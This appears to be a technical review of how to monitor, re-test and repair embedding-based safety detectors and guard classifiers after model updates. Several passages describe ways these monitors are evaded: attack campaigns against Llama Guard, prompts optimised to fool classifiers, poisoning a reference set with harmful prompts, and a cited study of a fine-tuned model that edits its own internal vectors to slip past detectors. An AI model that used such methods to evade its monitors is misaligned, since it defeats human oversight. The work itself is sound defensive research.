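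Ordinary variety in traffic can cause false alarms. When Leong tested the monitor on a mixture of harmless chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The reference scores should come from the same mixture as the live traffic and include its usual variation over time.

### A correction step that fails silently

Leong's system also tries to adapt after an alarm. It keeps labelled examples from before the change and gives more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. The correct weight is the *density ratio*, which is how many times as common an embedding is in the new traffic as in the old. The system estimates this ratio by training a logistic regression to distinguish old embeddings from new ones.

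With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, this regression can separate the two sets perfectly, even if the difference it finds is accidental. Every old example then looks completely unlike the new traffic and gets the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. Because all the weights are equal, the reweighting has no effect, but the program finishes without an error. This happened with three of the four classifiers, under all three kinds of shift that Leong tested.

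The *effective sample size*, a common diagnostic, can look good despite this failure. It measures how evenly the weights are spread, and a low value normally means that a few examples dominate. Here it was about 300 out of 300, the best possible value, because the weights were nearly equal, even though they were useless.

For each prompt, the system outputs a set of plausible labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. Compressing the embeddings to 32 coordinates restored the weights for both guard models. On public jailbreaks, the share of sets containing the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 coordinates, the weights collapsed again.

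The improvement does not show that the method adapts correctly. The stored examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, and reweighting harmless examples cannot show how the classifier treats harmful ones. The collapse is easier to interpret. For one of the small classifiers, Leong randomly divided embeddings from the *same* traffic into two groups. The regression told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53. Teams using this step should therefore test the regression on held-out embeddings and check that the weights differ.

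### Estimating the classifier's errors

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor estimated errors instead of scores. They train small logistic regressions on a safety classifier's internal vector to estimate the probability that the classifier's verdict agrees with the deployer's written policy. They use separate regressions for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" blocks something harmless. A language model produced the training labels by applying the policy.

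The monitor tracks how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95, and raises an alarm if either rate stays above its usual level. It tracks the two verdicts separately, so an alarm also indicates whether the classifier is probably missing harm or blocking too much.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated attack campaigns against Llama Guard 3, using ten categories of harm left out of the regressions' training data. After 2,000 ordinary items, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from 0 to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected the campaign in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By that point, about 7,300 items had passed since the campaign began, roughly 420 of them from the campaign. The monitor raised 14 false alarms on 90 streams without a campaign.

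A KS monitor of the classifier's scores did nearly as well. It also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on the same 90 streams. Average thresholded confidence, adapted to continuous monitoring, raised a false alarm on all 90. The share of low-confidence verdicts was 6.1% when its threshold was set and 7.3% in the traffic that followed, and this small difference was enough to trigger the alarms.

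Successive campaigns were harder to detect. After each alarm and repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the campaign's material to the reference traffic, so the monitor treated it as normal. Two of their five sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. In one of those two, more than half of the reference traffic had come from earlier campaigns by then. A team that updates its reference traffic after every alarm should therefore also keep the original for comparison.

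The method is vulnerable to backbone updates because the regressions that estimate errors are themselves frozen detectors. If an update changes the internal vectors, the error estimates may become wrong along with the detector's verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu kept the classifier fixed during their detection tests and retrained the regressions when they fine-tuned it. Their results therefore support using the method when traffic changes, but not when the model that produces the vectors changes.

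### Disagreement between classifiers

*Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring* (D3M), the method of Nguyen and colleagues, trains a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input. It draws many alternative predictions from this range for a batch of inputs and records the highest rate at which any alternative disagrees with the classifier's own decisions. It repeats this on batches of familiar data to learn which rates are normal. In use, it raises an alarm if a new batch's rate is above the 90th percentile of the rates from familiar batches.

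D3M can work with very small batches. On tissue images from a different hospital, it raised an alarm for 89% of batches of 10 images and 99% of batches of 50. On a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, the figures were 40% and 74%. On heart-disease records, the detection rate at 50 patients averaged 69% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. D3M raised few alarms on hospital data from later years, where the classifier's accuracy had hardly fallen.

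Nguyen and colleagues did not test safety detectors, and D3M may work poorly when the backbone changes. All the alternatives take the same embedding as input, so if an update moves a harmful prompt's embedding far into the region that used to contain harmless ones, they may all give the same wrong answer. D3M also draws each alternative's labels at random according to its probabilities, so confident outputs produce little disagreement. Noise that pushes scores away from zero could therefore reduce disagreement, unless the last layer's uncertainty grows enough to compensate.

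A separate classifier gives a more independent comparison. Leong compared the scores of two classifiers on prompts that had been optimised to fool one of them. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, disagreement revealed 37 of the 49 prompts that the first had passed, and the other 12 got past both. When both classifiers already judged the content harmful, disagreement flagged only 1 prompt in 50. This matters less because the first classifier's verdict should be enough to stop such a prompt. But low disagreement can mean that both classifiers are right or that both are wrong.

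For a frozen detector, the second classifier should not use embeddings from the same backbone, because a backbone update would change both classifiers' inputs at once. A classifier that reads the text directly avoids this problem. A team that uses a cascade often has one already and can run it on a random sample of the prompts the detector passed.

### The length of the embedding

Monitoring the length of the embeddings takes little compute, but it works only if done before the pipeline scales them to length 1. It would then detect the isotropic noise that Sahoo and colleagues simulated at σ = 0.02, but not a rotation or the typing errors in David and colleagues' tests.

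If the pipeline scales embeddings to length 1, the team can instead monitor their length after standardisation, which still varies. For the detector in the previous section's worked test, the same noise would increase the typical standardised length by about 11%, even with this scaling. This figure is calculated for isotropic noise, and a real update could change the length by much less or much more.

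Checking the length of the embedding vectors is most useful for finding gross errors, such as a missing scaling step or the wrong layer, that would make every vector much too long or too short. A vector's length, whether normal or unusual, does not show whether the detector still works.

### A schedule for one detector

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. In the normal model, it catches 72% of harmful prompts. It scores 20,000 prompts a day, of which 20 are harmful, so it should flag about 214 prompts a day. The team has stored 5,000 harmless prompts that resemble its traffic, 400 harmful prompts from all the categories the team cares about, and the scores for both sets. The limits in the table are examples calculated for this detector, not published standards.

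| When | Check | Alarm | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| each update | flags among the 5,000 harmless prompts (50 expected) | 25 or fewer, or 100 or more | the threshold no longer fits |
| each update | flags among the 400 harmful prompts (288 expected) | fewer than 248 | the detector misses more harm |
| each update | AUROC on both sets | a loss of more than 0.02 | the ranking is worse |
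| daily | 200 stored prompts sent through the live system | scores differ by more than rounding error | the model, the prompt format or the preprocessing has changed |
| daily | flags in live traffic (214 expected) | fewer than 170 or more than 258 | the traffic or the detector has changed |
| monthly | a text classifier reads 50,000 randomly chosen passed prompts, and people label those it flags | more than 25 harmful prompts (at most 14 expected) | the detector misses more harm, or users send more of it |
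| monthly | false-positive rate on a new labelled sample of harmless traffic, compared with the stored prompts | the rates differ by a factor of more than 1.5 | the stored prompts no longer resemble the traffic |

The AUROC limit is stricter than Duan's 0.05 because this detector starts with a higher AUROC. A fall from 0.98 to 0.96 would lower its true-positive rate from 72% to 56%, even if the threshold were reset to give 1% false positives. With these stored sets, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.005, so a loss of 0.02 is easy to distinguish from sampling noise.

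The daily run uses only 200 stored prompts because it compares identical inputs. If nothing has changed, each score should match its stored value apart from rounding error, which Khatri found to be tiny for ordinary changes of batch size. The team can therefore notice an unannounced model change within a day, even if the change is too small to affect the flag rate. The team should set the tolerance for score differences by repeating the run several times on an unchanged system.

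The limits on live flags are three standard deviations from the expected number. If prompts were independent, chance would cause about one false alarm a year. Real traffic comes in bursts and differs between weekdays and weekends, so the team should widen the limits after observing a few normal weeks.

The monthly audit covers about a twelfth of the traffic. If the text classifier wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand, people have to read about 64 prompts instead of labelling 50,000. If the detector's true-positive rate fell from 72% to 36%, the sample would contain about 32 missed attacks instead of 14. The audit would reveal that failure even if the flag rate hardly moved, as long as the text classifier recognises most of the attacks.

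The alarms are most informative when read together. If the live flag rate rises but the 200 stored prompts keep their scores, the detector has not changed and the team should look at what users are sending. If the stored scores have also moved, the team should run all three update checks, even if no one announced an update. If too many of the harmless prompts are flagged but the AUROC is steady, this indicates a misplaced threshold, which is the easiest of these failures to fix. If the AUROC has fallen, a new threshold will not be enough.

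The most dangerous case is when the detector flags the usual number of harmless prompts but far fewer harmful ones. The estimated-rate check and the live flag rate would both look normal, so the team would depend on its labelled harmful prompts to notice the drop. Until the team knows the cause, it should keep the old backbone in service or send more traffic to the text classifier.

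## Repairing a detector that has failed

The right repair depends on whether the detector still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. If its AUROC has not fallen and only its error rates have changed, a new threshold is enough. If the AUROC has fallen, the team can map the new embeddings back to the old coordinates or train a new detector. After either of these repairs, it must also check the threshold.

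### Setting a new threshold

The team runs its stored harmless prompts through the new backbone and the detector, then picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of them. The detector's weights and preprocessing stay the same. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts after seven updates, two of which they tested on two datasets. The false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With 1,000 fresh harmless prompts instead of the stored ones, it was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

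These figures are averages over many random divisions of the prompts, and resetting the threshold just once is less exact. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score. By calculation, the true false-positive rate then lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3%.

A new threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral-7B update from base to instruct, the detector with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. Its AUROC fell by only 0.006, but the loss was noticeable at a strict threshold. For the other updates, the detection rate with a new threshold was close to its old value or above it.

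The stored prompts must resemble the traffic that the detector screens. According to Shire and Kim's summary, *The Base Case* found that harmless prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The team must also keep other people from adding prompts to the set. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a reference set of 1,000, the re-set detector caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Those ten prompts had the highest scores in the set, so the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt. A few harmful prompts accidentally mislabelled as harmless could do similar damage. Since the highest scores determine the threshold, a team can guard against this by reading the twenty or so top-scoring prompts before it accepts the new value.

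Resetting the threshold also cannot restore detection of a kind of harm that the detector no longer recognises. Shire and Kim fine-tuned models to hide one category of harmful prompts at a time from a detector. For one of the three categories, three of five training runs cut the detection rate by at least 10 points at both the old and the new threshold, without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. The loss did show up when the detector was tested on labelled harmful prompts from the hidden category.

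### Repairs that use live traffic

A team that has not kept its harmless prompts might try to use live traffic instead. Shire and Kim tested two ways of doing this. The first moves the threshold to the same rank among the new scores, so that the detector flags the same share of traffic as before. The second, *restandardisation*, leaves the threshold alone and recalculates each coordinate's mean and standard deviation from new embeddings.

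| Repair | Prompts used | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| same share flagged | traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| same share flagged | traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| restandardisation | the detector's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| restandardisation | traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |

The second row shows what would happen if attacks increased at the time of an update. This kind of repair keeps the share of flagged traffic fixed. Harmful prompts would take up most of those flags, so the threshold would rise and the detector would become more permissive. On one dataset, the detection rate fell to between 21% and 23%.

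Restandardisation fails on ordinary traffic because traffic contains far fewer harmful prompts than the training set did. Half of the training set was harmful, so the original means lay midway between the two classes. Means from ordinary traffic lie almost at the centre of the harmless class, which raises every score by about half the distance between the classes. In the normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would then flag about 9% of harmless prompts instead of the target 1%. Shire and Kim measured a similar increase, to between 4.7 and 9.8 times the target, for detectors of about that quality.

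### Mapping new embeddings back to the old ones

If the AUROC has fallen because the embeddings have moved, the team can try realignment. It runs the same prompts through both backbones and fits a map from the new embeddings to the old ones. The prompts need no labels. Let xᵢ be the old embedding of prompt i and yᵢ the new one, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The map turns a new embedding y into

x̂ = x̄ + A(y − ȳ)

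where A is a square matrix. The least-squares version with a penalty on large entries, called *ridge regression*, picks the A that minimises

Σ ‖A(yᵢ − ȳ) − (xᵢ − x̄)‖² + λ‖A‖²

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The solution is A = M(S + λI)⁻¹, where M = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)ᵀ and S = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yᵢ − ȳ)ᵀ. The penalty matters because, for embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, A has almost 17 million entries, far more than 1,000 prompts can determine.

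The *Procrustes* version minimises the same squared error without the penalty, but allows A only to rotate or reflect vectors. The best map is A = UVᵀ, where U and V are the orthogonal matrices in the singular value decomposition M = UDVᵀ, and D is diagonal.

Realignment adds no work at run time for a linear detector. The detector's score on the mapped embedding is u·x̂ plus a constant, which equals (Aᵀu)·y plus another constant. The team can therefore store Aᵀu as the new effective weights and discard the map. Realignment produces these weights without using any labels.

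Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, detector, fine-tune, layer and training sample, using one map for each model, fine-tune and layer. The frozen detector did not need repair in 105 combinations, and realignment repaired it in the other 111.

| What the detector recognises | Combinations repaired, out of 54 | AUROC before the update | AUROC after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| personal information | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
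| harmful requests | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954 to 0.958 |
| high-stakes situations | 24 | – | – |
| unsafe prompts among safe look-alikes | 9 | – | – |

The AUROC values in the last two columns are stronger evidence than the count of 111, because they show almost complete recovery for the two kinds of detector that lost the most. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70, so a detector that had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet the second condition without any repair. However, the values in those columns are typical values for the best label-free version, and Duan did not report the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

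Shire and Kim did report it. They fitted both maps on 1,000 harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. The AUROC stayed healthy throughout, but their frozen detectors had not lost much AUROC in the first place, so this says little about repair. The false-positive rate was more than 1.5 times its target, or less than two thirds of it, in the following numbers of tests:

| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
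|---|---|---|
| first group, mostly base to instruct | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| second group, mostly between instruct models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| their own fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

A map can preserve the ranking of the scores and still leave the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose an update adds independent noise to the scores with κ = 0.5, and the team fits a map for the score alone on harmless prompts. Because part of the variation in the new scores is noise, least squares multiplies their distance from the mean by 0.8. The mapped scores then have 0.89 times the original spread, and a 1% false-positive rate falls to 0.5%. A Procrustes map cannot shrink the scores, so the spread stays at 1.12 times the original and the rate rises to 1.9%. Both maps give the same AUROC because they preserve the order of the new scores.

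Shrinkage may explain the ridge map's poor result, but the evidence is mixed. Shire and Kim incorrectly predicted how much each map would change the spread of the scores. When they fitted maps on a larger set that included harmful prompts, the better map depended on the detector. With the default penalty on large weights, the Procrustes map gave the more accurate false-positive rate in 6 of 7 updates, but with the stronger penalty they had selected, it did so in only 2.

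The team should realign first and then reset the threshold on the realigned scores, using different harmless prompts for each step. A map with millions of adjustable entries fits the prompts it was trained on more closely than new ones, so a threshold based on those prompts would be too optimistic.

Realignment is much harder to sabotage than a threshold. When Shire and Kim added up to 1% high-scoring harmful prompts to the fitting set, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests. This is probably because each added prompt still had its correct old and new embeddings, so it was a valid example for fitting the map.

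### Should every update trigger retraining?

If every update had the effect that Sahoo and colleagues reported for simulated noise, a team would have to retrain its detector after each one. According to Shire and Kim's summary, Das and Fioretto recommend retraining after fine-tuning and recalibrating after model updates in general. Duan recommends re-testing after any fine-tune and retraining only if realignment does not fix the detector.

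Retraining every time is easier to justify than this order suggests. Labels are the expensive part of training a detector, and they stay valid when the backbone is updated. A team that kept its training prompts can run a few thousand of them through the new backbone and fit a logistic regression in minutes. Realignment also requires running prompts through the new backbone, but retraining optimises the detector for its actual task and lets the team choose a different layer if the old one has become worse. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 for nearly half of Duan's detectors, so a team that retrains by default would often be right to do so.

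But after many updates, retraining would recover almost nothing. Quantisation rarely harmed Duan's detectors, and AUROC fell by no more than 0.0058 in any of Shire and Kim's 18 main tests. The Qwen2.5-7B update that lowered the accuracy of Das and Fioretto's detectors slightly raised the AUROC of Shire and Kim's detector, from 0.909 to 0.913. It also raised that detector's false-positive rate by a factor of 1.6, but a new threshold would have corrected this without retraining.

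Retraining has risks too. Because the new detector's scores can't be compared with those from past traffic, the team loses that baseline and has to validate the detector from scratch. If the new backbone was trained on some of the stored prompts, the new detector may look better than it is. Retraining also offers little protection against a model that has learned to evade detectors. Shire and Kim cite work by Lyons Keenan and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model learned to edit its own internal vectors and could still evade detectors that the researchers had refitted on its unedited vectors.

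The evidence therefore supports requiring a re-test after every update, but not retraining. When the re-test shows a real loss of AUROC, a team with labelled prompts can reasonably go straight to retraining. Realignment is most useful for a team that received its detector from someone else without the training data, or that runs many detectors on the same layer and can repair them all with one map.

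A team with many detectors may not be able to re-test them all at once. Predicting how much AUROC each detector has lost can help the team decide which to test first, but it cannot replace the tests. Duan trained a model to make this prediction from facts available before the re-test, such as the kind of update, the detector's original AUROC and the length of its weight vector. When he checked only the 30% of combinations with the highest predicted risk, he found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than with simpler ways of choosing. For a backbone that was missing from the model's training data, the predictions were barely better than a table of past averages.

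Retraining fails if the new embeddings no longer contain the information the detector needs. The team can tell because the new detector's AUROC on held-out prompts is also low. The team should then try embeddings from other layers and, if none of them works, use a classifier that reads the text.

### Training with noise

A developer can also make a detector less sensitive before any update. An obvious method is to add isotropic noise to the embeddings during training. For a linear detector, this has nearly the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Noise with standard deviation σ changes the score by a random amount δ, with mean 0 and variance σ²‖u‖². If L is the training error as a function of the score, then for small δ its average over the noise is

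average of L(score + δ) ≈ L(score) + ½ L″(score) σ²‖u‖²

The term proportional to δ disappears because δ averages to zero. For logistic regression, L″ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of harm. Training with noise therefore adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the effective weights, and prompts with p near 0.5 contribute most to it.

The penalty lowers κ only by changing the relative sizes of the weights, so that the detector relies less on directions in which embeddings hardly vary. Shrinking all the weights equally does not make the detector more robust. For example, halving every weight halves both the noise in the score and the natural spread of the scores, so κ stays the same.

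The table illustrates the effect with calculated results for the earlier detector, which has one wide and one narrow coordinate, after training with different amounts of noise.

| σ in training | AUROC without noise | κ at σ = 0.02 | AUROC at σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 4.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.005 | 0.82 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.73 |

Training with noise protects the detector but makes it give up useful information in the narrow coordinate. Training with σ = 0.02 lowers AUROC by 7 points when there is no noise. That loss brings no benefit if the noise never occurs, and real updates mostly move embeddings by a common rule instead. A developer who wants this protection should base the training noise on measured differences between versions of the backbone.

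*Randomised smoothing*, which averages over noise at run time, does not help a linear detector. The noise adds a random number with mean zero to the score, so the average score over many noisy copies of the input is the original score, and a majority vote over the copies gives the original decision.

### The ordinary penalty on weights

The usual penalty applies to the weights after standardisation, so it treats the wide and narrow coordinates in this example alike, and κ stays at 4.7 however strong the penalty is. The penalty does help when a narrow direction comes from coordinates that rise and fall together. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.98, their sum varies ten times as much as their difference. A detector that uses the difference needs weights ten times as large as one that uses the sum to change the score by the same amount, so its penalty is a hundred times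 as high. Embeddings have thousands of correlated coordinates, so this case may well be the more common one.

The strength of the penalty differs enormously between studies. Logistic regression in scikit-learn minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the training errors)

so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The default is C = 1. Shire and Kim tried eight values and selected 0.001 or 0.003 for every model, because those gave the best AUROC on held-out prompts. Sahoo and colleagues probably used the default with 7,000 comments, while Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts. Relative to the average training error, Shire and Kim's penalty was then about 700 to 2,200 times as strong. If Sahoo and colleagues instead applied the penalty in their printed equation, theirs was 6 to 19 times as strong as Shire and Kim's, and extreme sensitivity to noise would be even harder to explain.

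The direct evidence that a stronger penalty helps is limited but consistent with the theory. Across all layers and released updates, the largest AUROC loss that Shire and Kim measured was about a third smaller with the selected penalty than with the default. The stronger penalty did not reduce ordinary accuracy, since they had selected it for its AUROC before any update. Choosing C by validation is therefore a sensible precaution for any new detector. But the stronger penalty did not keep the thresholds reliable. The false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in eleven of the main tests, and all eleven used the stronger penalty.

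### Comparing prompts with fixed anchors

Bakker and Louizos change the detector's input instead of its weights. They choose a fixed set of prompts, called *anchors*, and describe each new prompt by the angles between its embedding and the embeddings of the anchors. With 300 anchors, the detector gets 300 angles, whatever the size of the backbone's embeddings. If h is the new embedding and a an anchor's, the angle is

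arccos( h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖) )

An update that rotated all embeddings in the same way would not change the angles between them, so it would not affect the detector. Bakker and Louizos's *global* version joins the vectors from several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, while their *local* version uses one layer.

One study trained detectors on XSTest, fine-tuned each of two Qwen2.5 models on refusals in four ways, and measured how many AUROC points the frozen detectors lost.

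| Backbone | Ordinary detector | Global anchors | Local anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |

Global anchors reduced the loss in every case, but probably not by cancelling rotations. In these tests, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' *old* embeddings, so a rotation of the new prompts would have changed their angles to the anchors. When they ran the anchors through the updated model, which should allow rotations to cancel, the global detectors did no better overall and sometimes clearly worse. Local anchors increased the loss on the larger model, which also suggests that using angles is not enough by itself. Part of the gain from global anchors may come from using more layers, because the global detectors use six layers at once, while the figures for ordinary detectors are averages over six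 single-layer detectors. Comparing the global detectors with an ordinary detector trained on all six layers would help to test this.

Anchors reduce accuracy only slightly on an unchanged model. On two other safety datasets, the global detectors had AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875, compared with 0.965 and 0.886 for ordinary detectors.

Anchor-based detectors differ more from ordinary ones when a developer switches to an unrelated backbone, where an ordinary detector's weights are close to useless. The team only has to run the anchors through the new model, without labels. When Bakker and Louizos moved detectors between six models this way, using the other models to choose the best source, the AUROC was 0.864 and 0.836 on the same two datasets. On three models from other families, it ranged from 0.575 to 0.876. The detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than the AUROC. A transferred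 detector could serve briefly while the team trains a new one, but the lowest AUROC is too close to chance to rely on a transferred detector without a labelled test.

### Training on the base model

Developers often produce several chat models from one base model. They could train a single detector on the base model and use it on all of them. *The Base Case* argues for this, and its subtitle says that such detectors "best withstand" later training. It compared detectors from base models with detectors from later checkpoints, testing each on the other checkpoints and on further fine-tunes. Tsatsos's results also support this approach, since his base-model detectors kept nearly all of their AUROC on instruction-tuned and distilled successors.

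The method preserves the detector's ranking of inputs but not the accuracy of its threshold. In nine of Shire and Kim's ten main tests with detectors from base models, the false-positive rate at least doubled after the update. A base-model detector may also miss a small improvement, because the instruct versions in their study separated the classes slightly better than the base models did, and refitting raised AUROC by a median of 0.006. A developer with many successors to protect therefore loses little by training only one detector, as long as each successor gets its own threshold.
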